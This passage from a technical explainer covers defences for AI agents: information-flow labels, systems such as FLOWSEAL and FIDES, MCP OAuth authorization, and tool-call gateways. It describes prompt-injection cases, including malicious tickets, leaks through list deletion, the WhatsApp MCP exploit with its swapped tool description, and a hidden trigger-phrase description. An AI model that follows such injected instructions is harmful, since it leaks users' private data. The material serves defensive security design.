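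The GitHub tool that reads files works on both public and private repositories, so a single label on the tool can't be right for both. Ntousakis suggests either splitting the tool in two or having the server report whether the opened repository is public or private.

The thesis contains only this case study and does not measure how many tasks an agent can still complete. SAMOS would also have a problem in the support company, because its labels cover only confidentiality and it treats public data as the dangerous kind. A ticket is confidential but may also contain an attacker's instructions. If `read_ticket` and `read_customer` are both "high", the labels do not stop a malicious ticket from making the agent look up another customer.

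### FLOWSEAL

Shim and colleagues designed FLOWSEAL to stop people from talking an agent into sharing data. It stores sensitive records, each listed with its owner and the people who may receive it. Code outside the model intercepts every tool call, tracks which records the agent reads, and looks up the recipient when the agent tries to write or share something. It allows messages to approved recipients and stops those to blocked ones. For anyone else, a separate model receives the protected records and the outgoing text, but not the attacker's conversation with the agent, and answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". The agent can also ask the records' owner for consent, which, if given, adds the recipient to the approved list for those records.

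In simulated tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, FLOWSEAL reduced leaks under all three attacks that had defeated the detailed consent prompt:

| Attack | Items leaked with the prompt | Items leaked with FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent to contribute to a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Asking it to delete false entries from a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Splitting the request between email and a shared page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

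Using GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent made little difference.

FLOWSEAL's agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks. The best alternative on this measure, a simpler prompt, completed 75.9% but had leak rates of 13.3% to 54.7% under the new attacks. The stronger prompt completed only 44.7% of tasks and leaked more than FLOWSEAL.

However, none of these ordinary tasks required sensitive data. Shim and colleagues also tested requests that the data's owner would approve if asked. FLOWSEAL's agent shared the data in 32.7% of those cases, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences, partly because it asked for consent less often. A support agent with this problem would often fail to give customers information they were entitled to.

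The researchers removed parts of FLOWSEAL to measure their contributions, using the shared-document attack for the leaks:

| Version | Items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Agent gets no instructions about the system | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Content check always blocks | 1.3% | 0% |
| Content check always approves | 24.9% | 79.4% |

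The agent completed nothing when the content check was set to block everything, because all the recipients were unknown and nobody answered its requests for consent. In this test, the labels alone would have stopped every message, and a model decided which ones could go. The proof that FLOWSEAL protects confidentiality has an exception for this model's mistakes, which are mainly missed paraphrases. The rise to 8.8% without instructions also suggests that the check misses more when the agent isn't trying to cooperate, although the paper describes those instructions as not critical to security.

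Shim and colleagues then connected an agent to real Gmail and Notion accounts through MCP and tried the attack that asks for false entries to be deleted. The agent leaked 34.7% of the items with the structured privacy prompt from Wang and colleagues, and none with FLOWSEAL. The test was small and counted only facts that appeared word for word on the Notion page, so it would have missed the paraphrases that the content check is most likely to let through.

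FLOWSEAL added about 1.7 cents to the cost of a simulated run and 37% to the time. It doesn't address prompt injection, so a company would need FIDES or something similar as well.

### Labels that grow too restrictive

Each source the agent reads can only remove readers from the set. If an employee handles O'Neill Dental's ticket and another customer's ticket in one session, the readers are {support staff, O'Neill Dental} ∩ {support staff, other customer} = {support staff}, so the agent can't answer either customer. Security researchers call this "label creep". Starting a new session for each ticket prevents it here, but not when one task needs several sources.

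Dividing a task among several agents can help, since each has its own context and label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated more than 9,000 tasks and measured the share of tool calls that involved a high-sensitivity label. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced that share. In the support company, one agent would read customer records and another would do everything else.

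The connections between agents also affected how many calls became sensitive. When a central agent passed on every message, it picked up every label, and the share of sensitive calls was about five percentage points higher than with direct connections. But connecting every pair directly takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20, and someone has to monitor each link. No arrangement eliminated label creep. The simulation didn't use language models, so it shows how labels spread under fixed rules but not how much work a real team of agents would lose.

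Another approach is to estimate which sources the model actually used and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) reports that this removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels for an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. Each miss removes a label that should have stayed, which could let data out. That risk might be acceptable for internal wiki pages but probably not for patient records.

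A company can also label smaller pieces of data, such as the fields of a customer record. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists choosing the right size for these pieces as an unsolved problem, because a model reads its context as one stream that mixes text from many sources. Storing data in variables avoids part of this problem, since each variable can keep its own label until the planning model reads its contents.

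### Labels that are wrong from the start

These calculations are correct only if the first label was right. For email, Costa and colleagues took the readers to be the sender and the recipients, and they note that the message may have been shared more widely. Leaving out readers only causes unnecessary blocks, but including someone who shouldn't have access leaks data. If the support company's ticket system still lists a contractor who left last year as a reader, every check will allow tickets to be sent to him.

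Integrity labels are just as easy to get wrong. GitHub's server labels everything in a private repository as trusted, but an employee may have pasted a customer's message into a private issue.

The FIDES test doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, and a real company doesn't know in advance where the attacks will be. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted after scanning it for injected instructions, but then the guarantee is only as reliable as the scanner.

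Even a correct reader set doesn't limit a message to what the recipient needs, so the company still needs its rules on fields and purposes.

### Leaks through what the agent does

An agent can reveal information without writing it down. In one attack, the attacker gives the agent a list that mixes real and invented details about a person and asks it to delete the invented ones. When the agent does so, the attacker learns that the remaining details are real. The agent copied nothing from a protected record, so there was no text to label.

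FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of leak. It guarantees only that labelled data won't flow directly into a forbidden call. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees which tools the agent calls can learn something from its choices. They argue that preventing such leaks completely would be impractical, because after reading anything private the agent could no longer call any tool whose effects an outsider might see.

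*SPA* (2026) labels decisions as well as data. If a program emails the supplier only when a customer's contract exceeds a certain value, the email inherits the contract's label, even if its text is just "Please call us". This works when the agent's plan is a program with visible branches. A model that decides each step as it goes has no such branches, but giving every call the label of the model's whole context has a similar effect.

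Each yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model reveals little, but twenty of them can distinguish 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 possibilities, enough to pick out one customer among a million. A company that lets these answers through should limit how many can leave in one session.

### Declassification

The hosting supplier isn't a reader of ticket 4812, so the basic rule bars it from receiving anything the agent wrote after reading the ticket. Under that rule alone, the fault would never get fixed. Declassification is a deliberate decision to let data reach people its label excludes, and most of the support company's useful messages to outsiders depend on it.

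The safest way is to have code release specific fields. A rule can let the supplier read what the `report_fault` tool sends if the error code is on a fixed list, the file size and time have the right format, and the account belongs to the ticket's customer. A malicious ticket might make the quarantined model report the wrong error code, but it can't put a patient's name in a numeric field.

Free text is harder because someone has to judge what it reveals. The company could let a model decide, as FLOWSEAL does, but a mistake would release data the label had protected. PRUDENTIA asks the user to approve the individual call. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users declassify a piece of data once for all later calls, but decided against it because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation.

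PRUDENTIA does let users do the equivalent for integrity, called endorsement, which changes data from untrusted to trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But like the Teams policy, it lets an agent in a trusted context send data to anyone, so endorsing an email can also remove the restriction on who receives the results. The user may not realise this. The support company can avoid the problem by checking the reader set in every context, so that endorsement affects only which actions the agent may take.

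Messages like the one about the apostrophe in "O'Neill" still need an employee's approval, which should cover only that text and that recipient.

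## Controlling who can use MCP servers and with which credentials

A label listing a ticket's permitted readers is useful only if software can identify who is requesting the ticket. Suppose the support company moves its ticket tools to a remote MCP server so that every employee's agent can use them. Anyone who can reach the server can then read tickets, unless the server checks each caller's identity and permissions.

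### Five versions of the rules

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* describes how a remote server should make these checks under the current specification, dated 28 July 2026. Authorization remains optional, so a server that answers every caller still complies with MCP. The rules apply only to servers reached over HTTP, while a local stdio server takes its credentials from its environment.

The first version of MCP had no authorization rules at all. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces what each revision added:

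| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization framework |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server they want a token for |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves with a metadata document |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server answered them; an older registration method is deprecated |

Dhamsania warns that a server built in MCP's first year probably relies on assumptions that later versions dropped. Updating the client doesn't fix this, because the server performs several of the most important checks. The company's inventory should record which version of the rules each server follows and whether it checks tokens.

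### How a client gets a token

OAuth lets a program use a service on a person's behalf without receiving that person's password. Suppose Dana, a support employee, uses a desktop agent made by another company. Her MCP client needs an access token from an authorization server, which logs her in and issues the token. In this example, the authorization server is her employer's login service. The MCP server accepts or rejects tokens but doesn't have to issue them.

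1. The client calls the ticket server without a token. The server refuses with HTTP status 401, and its reply can include the address of a metadata document and the permissions, called scopes, that the client needs.
2. The client fetches the document, which lists the authorization servers that the ticket server uses. It picks one and fetches that server's own metadata.
3. The client opens Dana's browser at the login service. The request identifies the client, the scopes it wants and, in a `resource` parameter, the ticket server's address.
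4. Dana logs in and approves the request. The login service sends her browser back to the client with a short code.
5. The client checks that the code came from the login service it chose, then exchanges the code for an access token.
6. The client calls the ticket server again with the token in a header. It must send the token with every request, and never in a web address, where logs would record it.

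The client also proves that it started the login, using a method called PKCE. Before step 3, it generates a random secret and sends only a hash of it. In step 5, it sends the secret itself, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret. A client must refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't support PKCE.

A malicious MCP server can abuse step 2 because it chooses the addresses that the client fetches. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, it could send a client running in the cloud to an internal address that returns the machine's own credentials. The client should accept only HTTPS addresses and block private network ranges, including after a redirect.

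### Identifying the client

Dana's client and the login service may never have dealt with each other before. The client can therefore use a web address as its identifier and publish a description of itself there. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires at least the first three fields of this example:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://agent-app.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Desktop Agent",
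  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The login service fetches the document and checks that `client_id` exactly matches the document's address. It also checks that `redirect_uris` contains the address the client gave for receiving the code. Parecki (2025) describes the result as trust based on domain names, where someone who trusts `example.com` can trust its client. Parecki co-wrote the underlying standard, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), which was still a draft in July 2026.

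The document proves who controls the domain, but not which program on Dana's computer is using the client's name. The address `127.0.0.1` means "this machine", and any program running on her computer can listen on it. A malicious program could present the genuine client's document, and Dana would see that client's name on the approval page. The login service must show the address that will receive the code, and should add a warning if that address is on the local machine. But Dana can't tell from the warning which program is listening, so the company also has to control what runs on her computer.

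A company that knows which clients its employees use can register them in advance and have its authorization server reject all others. Clients should prefer this method when it is available. The older method, dynamic registration, lets an unknown client register itself. MCP deprecated it in July 2026 but keeps it for authorization servers that don't support metadata documents.

Registering a client in advance creates credentials for one authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) includes a new rule that clients must store these credentials under the issuing server's name and never use them with another server. Without this rule, a ticket server that changed its listed authorization server could cause the client to send its old secret to an unknown server.

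### Checking the issuer

Over time, Dana's client will use many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker tricks the client into sending the malicious server a code that a legitimate server issued. PKCE doesn't prevent this because the client sends the secret along with the code.

Two checks protect the code. In step 2, the client compares the `issuer` field in the authorization server's metadata document with the identifier it used to find that document. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to discard the document if the two differ. The client then records the issuer, and in step 5 compares it with the `iss` value that comes back with the code. The two strings must match exactly, so even an extra slash causes a rejection.

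The second check has a gap because authorization servers should send `iss` but don't yet have to. If `iss` is missing, the client must reject the response when the server's metadata advertises that it sends the value; otherwise, the client continues without the check. The support company can close the gap for its own login service by sending `iss` and advertising that it does so.

### What the token contains and what the server checks

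An access token is often a signed piece of JSON. After the ticket server decodes it, Dana's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.support-company.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "https://tickets.support-company.example/mcp",
  "client_id": "https://agent-app.example/client.json",
  "scope": "tickets:read",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465400,
  "jti": "b81f6c02"
}
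```

Each field is called a claim. `sub` is the user and `client_id` is the program acting for her. `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry in seconds since 1970, and this token lasts ten minutes. `jti` is the token's unique ID, which helps investigators match log entries.

After checking the signature, the ticket server checks the claims:

| Claim | What the server checks | Reply if the check fails |
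|---|---|---|
| `iss` | It accepts tokens from this issuer | 401 |
| `aud` | The address is its own | 401 |
| `exp` | The time hasn't passed | 401 |
| `scope` | The scope covers this tool | 403 |
| `sub` | Dana may open this particular ticket | A refusal under the ticket system's own rules |

`aud` (audience) identifies the service for which the authorization server issued the token. It comes from the `resource` parameter in the client's request, which *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) calls "load-bearing". Suppose Dana also connects her agent to a malicious calendar server that accepts the same company login. If tokens had no audience, the calendar server could read tickets with the token her client sent it. The ticket server instead rejects that token because its `aud` is the calendar server's address.

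This protection works only if the authorization server uses `resource` to set the token's `aud` value and the MCP server checks that value. The client must always send `resource`, but an authorization server that doesn't support the parameter may ignore it. A builder can test whether the MCP server checks `aud` by sending it a valid token for another service and confirming that it returns 401.

The last check in the table is easy to omit because the token already seems to grant access. The `tickets:read` scope allows Dana's client to use the reading tool, but it doesn't allow Dana to read every ticket. *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes alone as a common mistake.

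### Stolen tokens and long tasks

Anyone who obtains Dana's token can use it, so the access tokens that Yan and colleagues found in server logs are dangerous. A ten-minute lifetime limits the damage, since most tokens in an old log will have expired. A further standard, DPoP, makes the client prove with each request that it holds a private key, so the token alone is useless. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from NIST, the US standards institute, recommends this for both people and agents. In September, NIST (2026) also published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

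Short access token lifetimes are inconvenient for an agent that works for hours. OAuth therefore provides refresh tokens, which the client exchanges for new access tokens without asking Dana to log in again. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, expects agents to make such long-running access more common. But a stolen refresh token can outlast many access tokens, so Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires authorization servers to replace the refresh token at each use for clients that can't keep a permanent secret, such as desktop programs. A support task usually ends within minutes, so the company would lose little by not issuing refresh tokens to the support agent. Without them, an agent left open overnight would lose its access.

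### Tokens for the next service

The ticket server fetches the files customers attach to their tickets from a separate file service. The token it received from Dana's client won't work there because the token's audience is the ticket server.

A developer might solve this by having the client send a token for the file service and the ticket server forward it unchanged. The MCP specification calls this token passthrough and forbids it. A server must not accept a token issued for another service, or pass on the token it received from the client.

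Passthrough undoes the audience check. If the ticket server accepts tokens meant for the file service, someone who steals such a token elsewhere can use it to fetch files through the ticket server. The file service may also assume that the ticket server checked the token, when the server only forwarded it. Investigators may not be able to tell from the file service's log which program made a request. And if the client holds a token for the file service, it can call that service directly and avoid any limits that the ticket server applies.

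The ticket server instead has to get its own token for the file service. The specification doesn't prescribe how. One way is to send Dana to a second approval page and store the resulting token under her name. If both services use the same login service, OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, avoids the extra page. The ticket server sends Dana's token back to the login service, proves its own identity and asks for a token for the file service. The login service can return one with these claims:

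```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.support-company.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "https://files.support-company.example",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "act": { "sub": "ticket-server" },
  "exp": 1796465400
}
```

`sub` is still Dana, so the file service can apply her permissions. `act`, short for "actor", records that the ticket server is making the request for her. The new token expires at the same time as the original, so the exchange doesn't prolong the access she granted.

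### One account for everyone

Many servers use a simpler design: a single service account fetches files for all users. Suppose Dana may read 20 files and the account can read 20,000. The file service checks only the account's permissions, so it allows any of the 20,000. Only the ticket server's code then prevents Dana's agent from fetching the other 19,980, whether Dana requests them or the agent follows instructions in a malicious ticket.

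| Credential used at the file service | Files it opens | Who appears in the file service's log |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | 20,000 | The account |
| Dana's password | 20, and anything else she can do there | Dana |
| Token issued for Dana | 20, read-only | Dana, through the ticket server |

Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* traces the problem to MCP itself, which doesn't inherently tell a server which user started a request. A server with broad privileges can then use them for a user who lacks them. A token with a `sub` claim identifies the user, but a server can verify the token, ignore `sub` and still use a shared account. A reviewer therefore has to follow the credential past the login page to the database or file service.

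Giving the agent Dana's password avoids the shared account, but the log then doesn't show whether Dana or her agent took an action, and the agent can do everything she can. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system operating them. The agent should then be able to do only what both its own permissions and Dana's allow. If Dana can read, answer and delete tickets but the agent has only the reading scope, the agent can only read them.

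A shared account is sometimes unavoidable, because an old database may have no separate users and a nightly report runs with nobody logged in. The company can limit the account to the fields and records that the job needs, and use a different account for each job. For a database without separate users, the MCP server must also check Dana's permissions before each query, and a bug in that check exposes whatever the account can reach.

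### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for them. In MCP, the deputy is usually a proxy server, which connects many clients to another company's service. If a proxy connects agents to an outside calendar service, for example, the service treats the proxy as a single client with one fixed identifier, whichever agent made the request.

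*Security Best Practices* lists four conditions that together make an attack possible:

- The proxy uses one fixed client identifier with the outside service.
- The proxy lets new clients register themselves.
- The outside service stores a cookie after a user's first approval and skips the approval page next time.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each new client before sending them to the outside service.

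If Dana has approved the proxy once, an attacker can register a new client with it and send her a link. When she opens the link, the calendar service recognises her cookie and the proxy's identifier. Her earlier approval covered the proxy as a whole, so she isn't asked to approve the attacker's client. The proxy then gives that client a code, which the attacker exchanges for access to her calendar.

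The proxy's operator often can't change the first condition, because many services don't let clients register automatically, and can't control the cookie, which belongs to the outside service. The required remedy is to remove the fourth condition by having the proxy keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before contacting the outside service. For a new client, the proxy shows a page with the client's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the code. Dana would see an unfamiliar name or address and could refuse.

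The proxy uses a random value, stored in the user's browser or on the server, to recognise a login it started. It must store this value only after Dana clicks "approve", because otherwise an attacker can skip the approval page with a crafted link. The proxy must also tie each approval to one client identifier, since a cookie recording only that Dana "has consented" recreates the original fault.

The proxy still needs this page when metadata documents replace dynamic registration. An attacker can publish a metadata document too, and a proxy that accepts every such document lets strangers use its fixed identifier. The proxy should therefore ask for approval of each new client, however that client identifies itself.

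### State handles

Some tools need several calls to finish a job, such as one to start a search through old tickets and another to get the results. Until July 2026, MCP had sessions that could link such calls. The current version has no sessions, so a server that needs to keep state between calls creates a handle, such as `search_1041`, and the model sends it back as an ordinary argument.

If the server returns results to anyone who supplies a valid handle, another employee could try `search_1042` and read someone else's results. Holding a handle must therefore never count as proof of identity. The server should also generate handles at random, let them expire and store each one with its owner:

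```python
def get_search_results(token, handle):
    user = verify(token).sub
    return searches[(user, handle)]
```

The user's name comes from the verified token, so the model can't change it. If another employee sends Dana's handle, the lookup finds nothing.

Backslash Security, a vendor, points out that handles now appear in the conversation, where anyone who sees the prompt, tool output or logs can copy them. If the server checks ownership, a thief also needs Dana's token to use a copied handle. Backslash's claim that a copied handle is valid anywhere until it expires is true only of servers that skip this check.

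Storing the owner doesn't keep Dana's own tasks separate from each other. If a malicious ticket contains a handle from one of her earlier searches, her agent can retrieve those results because she owns them. The support company can also store the ticket number, and have the application supply the current ticket number so that the model can't choose it.

### Minimal scopes and requests for more

The ticket server has three scopes: `tickets:read`, `tickets:reply` and `tickets:delete`. Dana's agent needs only the first to find out why an export failed. If it later tries to answer the customer, the server can reply:

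```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="tickets:reply"
```

The client then asks the login service for a new token that covers both reading and replying. This is called step-up authorization. Until Dana approves the request, someone who steals the agent's token can't use it to send replies. The log also shows when and why the agent gained the extra permission. If an operation needs several scopes, the server should list them all at once so that Dana doesn't have to approve them one by one.

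The rules for a client's first request, however, can lead it to ask for more access than it needs. The client should ask for the scopes listed in the server's 401 reply. If the reply lists none, it should ask for every scope listed under `scopes_supported` in the server's metadata. So if a ticket server's reply lists no scopes and its metadata lists all three, Dana's client will ask for permission to delete tickets before it has read any.

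The specification's reason is that a general-purpose client doesn't know what a scope such as `tickets:reply` means, so it asks for every scope and lets the user and the authorization server choose. Dana will probably approve the whole list because she needs to fix an export. *Security Best Practices* itself describes an attacker stealing a token that is powerful only because the server listed every scope and the client requested them all.

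The server's developer can resolve the conflict. `scopes_supported` is meant to contain only the scopes that basic use requires, and a server may require others that it doesn't list there. The ticket server should list only `tickets:read` and include the same scope in its 401 reply. If another company runs the server, the support company can't change the list, but an authorization server may issue fewer scopes than a client requests. If the support company's login service issues the tokens, it can refuse `tickets:delete` to every agent, even when the client requests it and Dana approves.

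Scopes also accumulate. When a client steps up, it should request its earlier scopes along with the new one so it doesn't lose a permission it still needs. By the end of the day, Dana's agent may hold every scope that any ticket required. A new login for each ticket would reset the scopes but annoy her. Short-lived tokens don't help if the client renews them with the same scopes. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent keep `tickets:reply` for the day but require approval each time for anything more dangerous.

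An attacker can also trigger a step-up. If the agent follows instructions in a malicious ticket to delete other tickets, the server refuses and the client asks Dana for the missing scope. Both the request and the client are genuine. Dissanayaka notes that OAuth can show that a grant is valid, but "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it". The approval page shows the scope but not the ticket that prompted the request, so Dana has little to judge by.

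### Central control by the employer

So far, Dana decides which servers her agent may use. She could approve a remote server that nobody at the company has reviewed. Enterprise-managed authorization, one of MCP's optional authorization extensions, gives this decision to her employer.

Dana logs in to her agent with her company account. When the agent needs to use the ticket server, its client requests a short-lived signed statement from the company's login service that identifies Dana, the client and the server. The login service issues the statement only if company policy allows that combination. The client then exchanges the statement for an ordinary access token from the ticket server's authorization server. Dana doesn't see a separate approval page for each server, and if she leaves the company, closing her account stops the login service from issuing new statements for any of them. Access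 tokens already issued still work until they expire.

The statement is called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, and NIST includes it among the emerging standards for agents. It is most useful when outside companies run the MCP servers, because each has its own authorization server. Those authorization servers must trust the company's login service, and the client must support the extension. The method can't stop an employee from connecting to a server that needs no token, so the company must still search for unregistered servers.

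Central control widens the effects of policy mistakes. If an administrator mistakenly allows the support agent to use the payroll server, Dana gets no approval page alerting her to her agent's new access. Tabata sees the current version of MCP as extending companies' existing identity systems rather than replacing them. Old mistakes in those systems, such as a contractor's account that nobody closed, therefore carry over to agents.

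### Delegation through several agents

Suppose Dana's agent asks a second agent to investigate the failed export, and that agent calls the ticket server, which calls the file service. The request that reaches the file service must identify Dana as the person who started it. The file service should allow only actions that Dana may take and that were permitted at all three handoffs, so that no agent can add a permission that an earlier one lacked.

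Token exchange can record such a chain by nesting one `act` claim inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "https://files.support-company.example",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ticket-server",
    "act": {
      "sub": "investigation-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "desktop-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

But under RFC 8693, a service should base its decision only on the user and the most recent actor. Any earlier actors named in the token are there only for information. If the company wants to bar the investigation agent from patient files, the login service has to apply that rule when it issues the token. It also has to make sure that every exchange narrows the scopes, because the standard doesn't guarantee this. NIST mentions a newer proposal, Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of the original authorization along the whole chain so that permissions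 shrink as agents delegate. WorkOS, which sells login software, advises companies with long chains of agents to "expect to pioneer".

NIST began studying these problems publicly in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards can work for agents. The paper consists mostly of questions. How should an agent prove that it may act on someone's behalf? How can a company give an agent minimal privileges before it knows what the agent will do? When an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive is the result, and may the user see it?

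Ordinary access tokens aren't enough to settle the last question. Dana may be allowed to see a list of customers with failed exports and, separately, a list of unpaid invoices. An agent could combine them into a list of customers who are likely to leave. Both tokens would be valid, but neither would show whether she is allowed to see the combined list. The paper proposes tracking where prompts and data came from, which is closer to information-flow control than to login management.

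The proposed project covers agents inside organisations, where the organisation can control both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not directly help the support company when a customer's own agent contacts the company's ticket server.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the responses. Its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, copied in November 2026, still lists the draft project description as a future step. NIST has also begun a series of blog posts, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. A company building an agent now has the basic standards for one user, one agent and one server,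 but no tested government design for a long chain. It can avoid much of the difficulty by having Dana's agent call the ticket server directly.

### What valid credentials cannot decide

UpGuard (2026) notes that nobody stole credentials in the GitHub demonstration of May 2025. Limiting the agent's token to one repository would have prevented the leak, but only because that user's task didn't need the other repositories.

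The support agent does need both customer data and email. With a token that has Dana as `sub`, the mail server as `aud` and `mail:send` as `scope`, it could send O'Neill Dental's contract details to the hosting supplier and still pass every check in the table.

A narrower token can help a little. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth standard, replaces a broad scope with a structured description of what the client may do. The company could use it to issue a token that permits email only to the supplier's help address. The agent then couldn't email the contract to a stranger, but it could still email it to the supplier. To prevent that, software has to check the finished message against the company's rules. The login service can't do this because it issues the token before the model writes the message.

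## Running tool calls through a gateway

The company can check finished messages by running its policy engine in a gateway between its agents and their tools.

### One email through the gateway

Suppose Dana's agent wants to report the failed export in ticket 4812 to the hosting supplier. Its client sends the gateway this request, shown here without the required `_meta` field:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
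Authorization: Bearer <Dana's token>
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_email

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "help@hosting-supplier.example",
      "subject": "Failed export",
      "body": "Export failed: /exports/oneill-dental/patients.csv exceeds 2 GB"
    }
  }
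}
```

The call then goes through eight steps:

| Step | What happens to this call |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the user and agent | The gateway verifies the token and finds that Dana's agent may use `send_email` |
| 2. Confirm the tool | It compares the tool's current definition with the one the company approved |
| 3. Validate the arguments | It checks that `to` holds exactly one address and that `body` isn't too long |
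| 4. Apply the transfer rule | It finds the rule for the supplier's help address and replaces the file path with `[file]` |
| 5. Attach a credential | It exchanges Dana's token for one that the mail server accepts |
| 6. Restrict egress | A network rule lets the mail server connect only to the company's mail relay |
| 7. Inspect the result | The gateway returns "sent" or a fixed error code to the agent |
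| 8. Record the decision | It logs the rule, the change and the outcome |

In step 1, a gateway can save time by caching a successful token check, but it may then accept a token the company has since revoked. For example, the 60-second cache described in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) keeps a revoked token working for up to a minute.

Step 3 has to cover the arguments the model writes. Amazon Web Services' *Secure agent tool usage* warns that some developers validate only user input, although the model's arguments can also contain malicious text or values of the wrong type. AWS also treats limits on the number of calls as a security control. For example, if the gateway allows five emails per ticket, a malicious ticket can't make the agent send 500.

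Step 4 needs the ticket number and the purpose of the task, which the support application, not the model, sends to the gateway.

For step 6, the NSA recommends a filtering proxy that allows outgoing connections only to specific addresses. This stops a compromised mail server from sending data directly to an attacker's website. The proxy doesn't limit who receives email, because the relay delivers to any email address, so the recipient check in step 4 is still necessary.

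### Exact rules and classifiers

Most of these steps can use exact rules, such as checking whether a token is valid or an address is on the list. Two steps may also need a classifier, which estimates whether a text belongs to some category. In step 4, a classifier can look for personal details that a search for the customer's known name would miss. In step 7, it can look for injected instructions in a tool's result. `read_ticket` may need this second classifier because it returns whatever the customer wrote, but `send_email` doesn't because it returns a fixed code.

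If the classifier misses a patient's name in this email, the exact rule on addresses still prevents anyone but the supplier from receiving it.

### Admitting a server

Step 2 depends on a registry of approved tools. AWS recommends recording each server's version, the classification of its data and a date when its review expires. An entry for the mail tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "server": "mail-mcp",
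  "version": "2.3.1",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "definition_sha256": "5a0c91...",
  "data_classification": "confidential",
  "allowed_hosts": ["relay.support-company.example"],
  "review_expires": "2027-06-01"
}
```

Someone reviews the server's code before adding an entry to the registry. The NSA advises using the strictest code audit the organisation has, and notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. The gateway must refuse any tool without an entry. In a common failure listed by AWS, the registry is only a document, so agents keep using tools that nobody has reviewed.

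The `definition_sha256` field holds a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool's name, description and argument schema. If any of these changes, the hash changes, and the gateway withholds the tool until someone has reviewed the new text. Harmless corrections also trigger a review, but a reviewer who sees only the changed words can approve them in a minute.

The gateway has to fetch the tool definitions and compare them itself. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a server *should* notify subscribed clients when its list of tools changes, but it isn't required to, and a malicious server wouldn't send the notification.

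Pinning works less well for remote servers. The company can keep version 2.3.1 of a server that it runs itself, but the operator of a remote server can change its code without changing the tool's definition, so the hash would still match. For remote servers, the company has to rely on regular reviews and strict limits on what it sends them.

A reviewer has to read a tool's description before approving the tool, because a short trial might never trigger an attack hidden there. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a malicious tool description that has no effect until the user types an ordinary phrase, such as "thank you". The agent then forwards the conversation to the attacker.

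### The WhatsApp case

Pinned descriptions would have stopped the main attack in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the demonstration that the NSA recounts. The malicious server, connected alongside a genuine WhatsApp server, offered a tool that returned a fact of the day, and the user approved the tool. The next time the server started, it changed the tool's description to include instructions about WhatsApp. When the agent later sent a WhatsApp message, it addressed the message to the researchers' number and included the user's chat history.

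The data left through the genuine server's `send_message` tool, and the agent never had to call the malicious tool. A sandbox around the malicious server therefore would not have stopped the leak. Cursor, the coding application in the test, asked the user to approve the message, but its dialog showed a phone number instead of a contact's name, and the text appeared to be only "Hi" unless the user scrolled right.

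The missing recipient check matters more than the changed description, because the researchers also attacked the agent without a malicious server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. The agent read it in the list of chats and leaked details of the user's contacts. Pinning can't prevent this, since no tool description changed. A rule that allows messages only to the person the user chose would have stopped both attacks.

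### Log-To-Leak

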